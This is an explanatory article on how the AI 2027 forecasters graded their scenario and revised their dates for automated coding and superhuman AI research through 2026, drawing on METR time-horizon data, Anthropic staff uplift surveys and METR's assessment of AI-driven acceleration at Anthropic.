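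Some readers thought this was too generous. For the 82% score, the model made several attempts at each problem and a scoring system picked one. The post credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% in August on the same basis, but the authors' own grading used 74.5%. The OSWorld scores came from a repaired version of the test, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than on the original and OpenAI's Operator scored lower.

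One reader calculated that SWE-bench scores had risen by two percentage points a month instead of the predicted three, or about 67% of the predicted pace, even when counting results that used multiple attempts. He added that scores had risen by only 1.8 points since May, and that at this rate they would reach the predicted score of 85% more than 60% behind schedule. Estimates from this one benchmark could therefore put progress at almost anywhere from 20% to 80% of the predicted pace, depending on the test set-up and the starting date.

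### Newman's objection

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, accepted the authors' figures but thought the average obscured the most important one. The scenario's later events happen because AI speeds up AI research, and the measure of that speedup, uplift, had the lowest score, 17%. Newman argued that the 65% mostly reflected things not directly connected to AI's real-world usefulness, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. He acknowledged that revenue was doing much better.

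Kokotajlo replied that revenue had kept growing since the grading and was now higher than the scenario predicted. He thought this mattered because revenue is "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities". Customers presumably pay for work that AI does for them, and a company's income is easier to measure than its researchers' productivity. Newman answered that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology but still low if AI were as capable as its benchmark scores implied. Revenue is also a poor measure of uplift, since a company can sell many subscriptions without speeding up its own research.

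Kokotajlo and Lifland also explained that the 17% was a score for pace and did not mean that uplift had reached only 17% of its predicted level. They had written the scenario before METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, and had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Kokotajlo said uplift was growing about as fast as they had expected, but from a lower starting point.

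If he is right, the method gives a badly misleading date for this measure. At 17% of the scenario's pace, uplift advanced about six weeks along the scenario's path in nine months, which left it seven and a half months behind. If it then grows at the predicted rate, the delay stays the same and AC arrives in August 2027. The method stretches the timetable in proportion and gives 2035.

A weaker form of Newman's point still holds, because his preferred measure was still well behind schedule. That measure was also the least certain, and Lifland called the estimate "more of an educated guess". In a company survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding uplift of 2. Lifland and Kokotajlo inferred from this that the uplift for software research as a whole was much less than 2. In the scenario, that broader uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026.

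### The August 2026 grading

The authors added a note to their February post saying that, as of July, new data pointed to a pace of about 75%. Their August update gave the wider range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They also changed what they graded:

- They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, as too old.
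- They left out the computing budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, for lack of data.
- They scored uplift from public models and from companies' internal models separately, where they had previously used one estimate for both.

Dropping old predictions makes sense if the aim is to learn how things stand now. But some of the rise from 65% may come from removing SWE-bench, which had one of the worst results in February. Removing the compute predictions, which had mostly been on pace, could have lowered the figure.

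The AI Futures Project called the scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", "very on-point", and its account of mid-2026 "more of a miss". AI 2027 describes the Chinese government recognizing the importance of AI in mid-2026, merging the country's AI projects and giving them priority in acquiring computing power. The group thought it would have heard if that had happened. Some details about China were closer. For example, the group estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, compared with about six in the scenario.

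AI 2027 also got security wrong. By then, the scenario's OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The authors doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was secure against the AI agents of the time, though the companies might do better if the standard covered only theft of the models themselves.

AI 2027's largest error concerned public salience, meaning how much the public has AI on its mind. The authors had chosen a survey to measure it, and the survey showed no increase. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more salient to them than it had a year earlier. A forum reader trusted the survey more, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. The error makes the scenario a less accurate description of the world, but it shouldn't push the date for AC later,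 because public attention has little to do with how fast AI improves.

### Whether delays stretch in proportion

A proportional delay can make sense even when progress accelerates. Suppose that, at each level of ability, AI improves at 75% of the speed in the scenario. The whole path then takes a third longer, including the part where AI speeds up its own development. The method works only if that percentage stays the same, and there are good reasons to think it won't.

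In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff would affect the scenario's timeline. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They fitted their forecasting model to those dates, then added the slowdown and got mid-2028 to mid-2030. Even mid-2028 was earlier than either author's median for full coding automation.

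The cause of progress also changes partway through the scenario. People do nearly all the research in 2025, and AI makes it only about 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. The grades for 2025 therefore measure how fast people and money were improving AI, but they are weak evidence of what happens once AI does most of the work, which critics of the scenario dispute. One reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* said that his technical expectations hardly differed from the scenario's until the start of 2027. He mostly did not expect the later jump, when AI takes over the research, and the 2025 results could not have shown whether he or the scenario was right.

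The post's writer also worried that small delays might compound if acceleration depends on reaching certain abilities by certain times. An AI that arrives three months late also starts helping with research three months late, but that alone doesn't change the proportion, because its help was always due to begin at that level of ability. The larger danger is that AI reaches the expected benchmark scores but helps with research less than the scenario assumes. Progress could then fall further and further behind after a promising start.

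The pace can also rise. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario, although uplift had been the slowest measure in February. Either the pace rose sharply or the earlier estimates were poor, and neither supports a constant pace of 65% or 75%. Kokotajlo gave the method only a small role in his August forecast for AC, using the 75% figure to bring it forward by one month.

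### Authors grading themselves

The authors had an interest in a good result and made many of the choices that determined it. They had the most freedom in the time-horizon comparison, because they chose the path to compare against after discovering that their published graph was wrong. This choice will matter even more for 2026. The path from the April model reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of that year, while the path they built with the newer model to match the scenario's speed reaches a horizon of about a year. An AI with a three-month horizon would count as far ahead of the scenario on the April path but far behind it on the newer one.

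Some of the verbal grades were lenient. The authors judged the bioweapons prediction on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved to stricter safety levels. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that these moves were partly precautions, since Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for its stricter level. Another commenter pointed out that companies were releasing their best models much sooner after building them than the scenario suggested. One of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

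The numbers show less sign of favouritism. In February the authors chose the lower of two averages, published a spreadsheet of every prediction, and scored uplift against their original estimate even though they thought the result was arguably too harsh. Their figure of 65% was also well below the 80% an outsider had calculated from two benchmarks.

A pace below 100% was expected because the scenario had always been faster than the authors' medians. For SC to arrive in mid-2030, in line with Lifland's April 2025 median, events would have had to move at only about 37% of the scenario's pace, and even the February grade put the pace much higher. Other forecasters had also underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have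 the best records in predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it too, and mostly only the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it, slightly.

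## April and August 2026: earlier dates again

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published on 2 April 2026, moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (AC) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. The update lists only changes to the model's inputs, whereas most of the shift to later dates in 2025 had come from repairing and rebuilding the model itself.

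### Faster doublings and a shorter requirement

In January METR had released a revised task set, with about 230 tasks instead of 170 and more long ones. On the new set, time horizons had doubled about every four months over 2024 and 2025, and about every three months in 2025 alone. In February METR added results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

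The authors listed the new tasks, the new results and the shorter doubling time as three separate reasons, but the first two matter mainly because they support the third. Part of the change came from remeasuring older models rather than from new progress.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AC would require, from three working years to one. Going from one year to three takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, so at four months each the lower requirement saves about six months. It saves less if doublings get faster, because the doublings no longer needed would have been the shortest. The simple calculation below leaves out the rest of the model and starts from a horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026, roughly that of Opus 4.6.

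| Kokotajlo's inputs | AC if the pace is constant | AC if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5-month doublings, three years required | Autumn 2031 | Mid-2029 |
| 4-month doublings, three years required | Spring 2030 | Summer 2028 |
| 4-month doublings, one year required | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2028 |

The shorter doubling time accounts for most of the change. It brings the date forward by 18 months if the pace of doubling stays constant and by 11 months if it speeds up. The lower requirement brings it forward by six and two months, respectively.

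### How firm the new measurements were

METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but this figure depends heavily on the method of analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that the estimate would have fallen to nine hours if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it did. Its failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve drops to a 50% success rate at a longer task length.

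Leaving out METR's public tasks lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a few RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were legitimate. Task lengths are also uncertain, and about a fifth of the lengths that researchers only estimated are off by more than a factor of four.

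On 3 March METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

All this affected the forecast less than one might expect, because the authors' model uses the 80% horizon. That horizon was only a little over an hour for Opus 4.6, and both the March correction and most of METR's alternative methods raise it. Even if the current horizon is off by a factor of two, the forecast shifts by only one doubling, or about four months. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it affects each of the 11 or 12 doublings in the forecast.

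In December, Kokotajlo had expected the fast pace to slow once companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. Some forum readers still expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The April update did not address this possibility, beyond noting that the new models had stayed on the fast trend.

### Evidence or judgement

Kokotajlo attributed the lower requirement to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". This could be real evidence for lowering it, because the required horizon is a guess about how useful an AI with a given horizon would be to a company. Opus 4.6 showed how useful an AI with an 80% horizon of about an hour was. If it could do more of a company's coding than he had expected at that horizon, a shorter horizon should be enough for AC.

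But if Opus 4.6 impressed him because it could do longer tasks, he had already counted that in the shorter doubling time. He did not say what he had expected an AI with a one-hour horizon to be able to do, so nobody else can check whether he counted the same improvement twice. The update mentions no such change by Lifland, who had seen the same model. The cut was therefore mostly judgement, and so was the figure it replaced. In the forum comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader inferred that the forecasts were fairly sensitive to how impressive new models seemed in general, and one of the authors agreed.

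Greenblatt, who in 2025 had moved his forecast to a later date, documented a similar change of mind in more detail. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had given AI agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of it.

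The projects were easy to check automatically, so the agents could write tests and keep correcting their mistakes. He thought the 50% horizon on such tasks, when they needed few new ideas, was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be four times as long. The agents did much worse on a hard AI research problem, making between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress, because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. His results support the view that METR's horizons understate AI's ability at some kinds of programming. They are weaker evidence for a lower AC requirement, because AC has to cover all of a company's coding, including the parts that are hard to check.

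The authors also cited the commercial success of Claude Code, which had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner than they did. They argued that if nobody at these companies thought AC was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be some evidence for it. They acknowledged that many other researchers expected later dates.

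### Two new anchors

The April forecast still depended on how long a time horizon AC requires, and reasonable estimates ranged from a month to more than a century. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate how capable an AI must be to automate coding, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue. Each method, or *anchor*, sets the level of capability that AC requires, and the same simulation then estimates when the leading company will reach it. Each author combined the three results using his own weights, and Kokotajlo gave uplift about half the total weight.

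The model already predicted coding uplift, so the authors did not need a new equation. It represents the share of coding tasks AI can do as an S-shaped curve. Until August, the authors used the required time horizon to set where this curve reached 100%. With the uplift anchor, they instead enter how fast uplift is growing now. That fixes the curve's steepness, and the model calculates where the curve reaches 100%.

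The authors related the leading company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. They extrapolated this relationship to the revenue they thought a company would have when it reached AC. Because they expected growth to slow soon, they used a current revenue growth rate of five- to sevenfold a year instead of Anthropic's tenfold.

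The authors preferred uplift because they found it clearer how much uplift AC would bring than how long a horizon or how much revenue it would require. They also expected uplift to grow roughly exponentially for some time, so the answer depends less on whether growth speeds up. Uplift is hard to measure, unlike revenue, but revenue is a weaker indicator of coding ability. A company can earn more by giving customers a larger share of its computing power or by raising its margins, and competition can hold its revenue down even if its AI is excellent. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog trusted revenue least of the three measures, arguing that much of it came from trial projects and supplier-financed deals, which could keep growing while capability stood still.

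### The three-parameter model

The authors also published a simplified version of the uplift method that anyone can work through by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only what AI adds. The time until AC is then:

time to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus one would double every five months, and that uplift would be 20 at AC. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. From 2 in mid-August 2026, uplift would reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November and 17 in April 2028, then pass 20 in May 2028.

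Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Input changed | Date of AC |
|---|---|
| None (2 now, 5-month doublings, 20 at AC) | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift now 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift at AC 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | Early 2030 |

The uplift at AC makes little difference. The full model gives about 32, but the authors lowered it to 20 because the model doesn't account for AI being less efficient than people at some coding tasks. That choice brings the date forward by only about four months.

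A reader of the project's blog questioned whether uplift can show that a company no longer needs programmers, since AI might make every programmer 20 times as productive and still be useless without one. One of the authors replied that AI was gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift was a fair indicator of how close it was to doing all of it. The reader later thought the error could run in either direction. Managers might start giving work directly to AI well before uplift reached 32, or the best programmers' uplift might pass 32 while companies still needed them.

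With Kokotajlo's inputs, the full uplift-based model gave a median of October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple version. In the full model, AI speeds up its own development and doublings take less time as it approaches AC.

### Measuring the current uplift

Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for current uplift. The figure comes from an experiment that METR began in August 2025 to follow up its earlier trial, using the same design with 57 open-source developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), an uplift of about 1.2. The 47 new developers were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower), an uplift of about 1.04.

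METR thought both figures were probably too low, because the study was missing the developers and tasks that AI would speed up most. More developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their reported times unreliable.

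Selection does seem to have mattered, but the data are not enough to determine how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The developer who gained most was about 25% faster. An uplift of 2 would mean working 100% faster, so Kokotajlo's estimate requires either much larger gains on the missing tasks or much better results with the AI of 2026. Both are plausible, but the experiment did not test either. The 1.04 figure is also not a firm lower limit, since both intervals include the possibility of no speedup.

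Kokotajlo's higher evidence came from Anthropic, which had asked its staff about productivity several times:

| Survey | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 researchers, 6 of whom gave a figure | Median 1.25, range 1.15 to 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | Median 2, range 1.3 to 8 |
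| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Technical staff | Geometric mean of about 4 |

The authors calculated the growth of uplift from the second and fourth rows. Uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, so they dated it to when the trend would have reached its level, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised this to five, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

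The starting value of 1.25 deserves more doubt than the authors gave it. It comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* and rests on six answers from people chosen among the heaviest users of Claude Code. A month earlier, 132 staff had reported a larger average gain of 1.5. If we start from 1.5 and make the same correction for Mythos Preview, uplift minus one doubled in a little over five months instead of 3.5. That agrees well with Kokotajlo's final estimate, but it also means that choosing a different survey can lengthen the doubling time by half.

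The surveys also differ in who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers. The authors accepted that staff probably overestimate uplift, but argued that this would not affect the doubling time much unless the bias had grown. That is true if people exaggerate AI's contribution by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate their total output by a constant factor. If they always overstated their output by 20%, the true uplifts would be lower, at about 1.04 and 3.3, but growth would be faster, with uplift minus one doubling almost six times instead of 3.6.

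### What an uplift of 4 would mean

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises the last survey for leaving "productivity" undefined. Greenblatt distinguished several things staff might have meant. One is that AI increases the company's output as much as if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Another is that this week's tasks would take four times as long without AI. The second is a much weaker claim, because people with AI do many small jobs they would never have bothered to do by hand. In the August 2025 survey, Anthropic (2025) found that 27% of the work staff did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done.

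Greenblatt's own guess for the first kind of uplift was 1.55 across all work and 1.75 for research engineering. He wrote that if he came to believe it was 4, his median for AC would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

Anthropic estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power. Staff initially credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions, but each was smaller or different on closer inspection. In another survey, only one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

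A different kind of evidence pointed to a higher uplift than Kokotajlo's estimate. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated what this implies for researchers' total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, their total output grows with the square root of their code output, so it rises by a factor of √8 ≈ 2.8. He got nearly the same answer under a range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work.

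In that simplest case, coding itself would be eight times as fast, far above Kokotajlo's estimate of 2. But AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same purpose, and people also use it to write code of little value. Kwa calculated that if AI's code were 1.8 times as long, researcher uplift would be only about 2. His central estimate was about 2.5, though some of his METR colleagues disagreed.

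Estimates of current coding uplift therefore ranged from almost nothing to a factor of eight. Kokotajlo's estimate of a factor of two is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on how he weighted sources that measured different people, tools and kinds of work.

### How independent the three methods were

Kokotajlo got similar dates for AC from time horizons, uplift and revenue. He was struck that they agreed "independently", and said that he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. He took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident in the forecast, and thought the mid-2027 date from the grading of the scenario was close enough to count as further support.

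The methods use different data, so a flaw in METR's tasks would not affect the revenue figures. But Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three after months of publishing forecasts for AC, and someone who expects AC around 2028 can easily choose inputs that produce that date. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in a footnote that the authors might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

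The three methods could also fail together, so their agreement is better evidence against a mistake in one of the anchors than against a mistake they have in common. They use the same simulation, including its assumptions about computing power and how AI speeds up research. Much of the evidence for all three comes from the boom in coding agents in 2025 and 2026, and from Anthropic in particular. If that boom was temporary, growth in horizons, uplift and revenue would all slow at once.

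The estimates that agreed also all came from one person. When three people used the same methods, their forecasts were more than two years apart.

### Three forecasters

The August update was the first to include a forecast by Halstead. From then on, the authors based all their dates on the assumption that AI would progress as fast as is technically feasible.

| AC, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
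|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median was about seven months earlier than in April, and Lifland's was about half a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues called the change slight and considered the better methods and evidence more important than the new dates.

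The authors agreed more about how early AC might arrive than about how late. Their 10th percentiles were within five months of each other, but Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was 20 years before Halstead's and 40 years before Lifland's. They disagreed partly because they chose different inputs. For instance, Lifland thought time horizons and uplift were both doubling more slowly than Kokotajlo thought.

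They also trusted the model to different degrees. Kokotajlo adopted its date for AC almost unchanged and narrowed the range. Lifland again added time for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident with his inputs, so he lowered its probability of AC arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and of AC arriving by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

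One of Halstead's concerns was that AI's honesty and judgement might improve more slowly than its technical skill. A company can't leave its coding to a highly skilled AI that is careless with the truth, so uplift could grow less than expected even while benchmark scores kept rising. He also had reasons to expect earlier dates. Early results from P-Zero Research, a new Australian organisation, suggested that Claude Opus 5 had about as much research taste as human experts on tasks with checkable answers. He reasoned that if AI was already that good at choosing experiments, human-level coding was probably closer too.

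The update slowed simulated progress after AC by including the time a company needs to train a new AI with improved algorithms. The model had previously applied each improvement immediately. This change made the very fastest takeoffs less likely. A reader of the project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo's estimated chance of AGI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%, even though his median had moved earlier, to November 2028.

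Another reader found it odd that Kokotajlo and Lifland kept publishing such different dates, and said he would not change his mind much if they could not persuade each other. Their AC medians were a little over two years apart in January and about as far apart in August, when Kokotajlo's was 15 months away and Lifland's was 41 months away. One of the authors said the persistent gap was causing him "angst" and thought they should discuss it more among themselves.

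## November 2026: the forecast returns to 2027

On 10 November 2026, less than three months after their August update, the authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's August median for automated coding, an easier milestone, was January 2030, so his SAR forecast moved earlier by more than two years. The authors had several kinds of evidence, but the biggest influence was an assessment of Anthropic that METR had published on 5 November.

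### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

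The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, then gained about 29 points a year from October 2025. METR estimated that the rate had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The ratio depends on the method used to estimate the difficulty of the tests, and METR's alternative methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 may understate Anthropic's progress. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would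 not have been surprised by a ratio near 1.3 or 3.

That judgement covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. Lorica doubted how far it applied to more complex work. This doubt matters especially for SAR, because choosing a research direction is among the least well-specified tasks in an AI company. When Greenblatt tested AI agents on a hard research problem earlier in the year, they were worst at finding good ideas.

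METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026. Some of the interviews show how AI might have this effect. In *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, one researcher said that some ideas used to take a day or two just to code and run, and that he was willing to try more of them now that AI did that work. Others gave agents ten ideas at once to implement and test, or had AI monitor experiments as they ran.

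Readers cannot check most of this. The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information and METR to disclose the removals. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress, the main research inputs and part of the evidence on what AI contributed. It left in the benchmark trend, so outsiders can examine the figure of 1.9. For the 80%, they largely have to trust METR, which wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

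Anthropic's private estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that the private version of the same document was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both organisations used Anthropic's data.

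The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

### From METR's estimate to a factor of 1.7

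The forecast depends on how much AI itself speeds up progress, because that part of the speedup should grow as AI improves. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's two numbers, a doubling of the pace and an 80% share of the speedup due to AI, that AI was raising the overall pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate.

Taking 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives that result:

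2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

On this scale, AI multiplies the pace by 1.74, everything else multiplies it by 1.15, and the two together make 2. Someone who instead takes 80% of the extra speed gets 1.8 from a doubling and 1.72 from the measured 1.9. The choice of formula therefore matters little. The two numbers that go into it matter much more:

| Total acceleration | Due to AI, if its share is 80% | Due to AI, if its share is 50% |
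|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of what would not surprise METR) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models included) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 (METR's overall judgement) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 (high end of what would not surprise METR) | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produced the fastest progress, the August version of the forecasters' own model gave less than a 4% chance that by November 2026 AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7.

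To compare the figure with *AI 2027*, the authors fitted their model to the scenario's path and found that the scenario reached the same pace around April 2027, five months later than the date METR's estimate implied. In the scenario, AI speeds up the fictional company's algorithmic progress by half in early 2026, but algorithms are only one source of progress, and an algorithmic improvement makes a model more capable only after it is used in a new training run.

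### How much faster the researchers would have to be

An AI that speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 must speed up the people doing the research by considerably more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, using a full doubling of progress as its example. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

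First, AI does not speed up the growth of training compute. For effective compute to grow twice as fast, software progress therefore has to triple if software has been contributing half of the growth, or become 2.5 times as fast if it has been contributing two-thirds. Second, researchers need computing power for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumed that the two are about equally important, so that research output grows with the square root of labour. To allow for some uncertainty about the speedup, she assumed that software progress would be two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labour.

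Diminishing returns raise the figure again, because holding the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra thought that after several months the necessary uplift might be about tenfold. She compared this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Hiring ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

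She found that this agreed surprisingly well with reports from Anthropic's staff. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, the uplift they reported had reached 12 by October 2026.

By the same arithmetic, a factor of 1.7 requires software progress to be only 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast and labour only four to six times as productive, before any allowance for diminishing returns. That increase in labour productivity is still far above the coding uplift of 2 that Kokotajlo had assumed in August, and coding is only part of a researcher's work.

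### Six ways to date a superhuman researcher

Lifland and colleagues used five simple methods and a modified version of their full model to estimate when SAR would arrive:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste, extended at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
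| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's model of AI improving itself | During 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The second method, the simplest, extrapolates the recent rate of improvement in AI capabilities to estimate when AI will have the research taste of the best human researchers. It leaves out any further speedup from AI contributing to research. The two dates differ only in whether the calculation accounts for uncertainty in the inputs.

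Each new point on the index has recently raised uplift by a larger factor than the point before, and the third method extends that growth in a straight line. It gives December if the staff's reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI was automating hardly any research a year ago, which would make the whole speedup recent. The fourth method extends a graph Anthropic had published of how the shares of research tasks at different levels of automation have changed.

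Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought built the toy model, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone are enough to keep progress accelerating. The authors inferred that SAR would have to come in 2027. That inference depends heavily on the condition, and in December 2025 their own model had put the probability of accelerating takeoff from research taste alone below 50%.

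The latest date comes from the method that uses the staff's own reports of uplift and assumes exponential growth. The authors said this date could be too late, because exponential growth may be too cautious an assumption for a process that speeds itself up, or too early, because the staff may be overestimating how much AI helps them.

The full model gave the earliest date because it lets AI keep speeding up research. The forecasters did not change its equations or input ranges. They ran it many times and discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for SAR was February 2027, three months after the forecast appeared.

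In those runs, AI reached the research taste of a median human researcher unusually early. In the middle run it did so by September 2026, compared with May 2030 under Kokotajlo's inputs of December 2025. Some evidence supported a change that large, such as the early results from P-Zero Research that Halstead had cited in August, though those covered only tasks with checkable answers.

The authors also tried keeping only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November, which gave later dates. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 means the part due to AI grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every three and a third months. In most runs that match only the November figure, that part grows even faster, so they reach SAR sooner.

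Filtering can mislead when the model gave the observed result almost no chance of happening. It can explain the result only through an extreme combination of the model's inputs, even if the measurement is wrong or the model leaves out the real cause.

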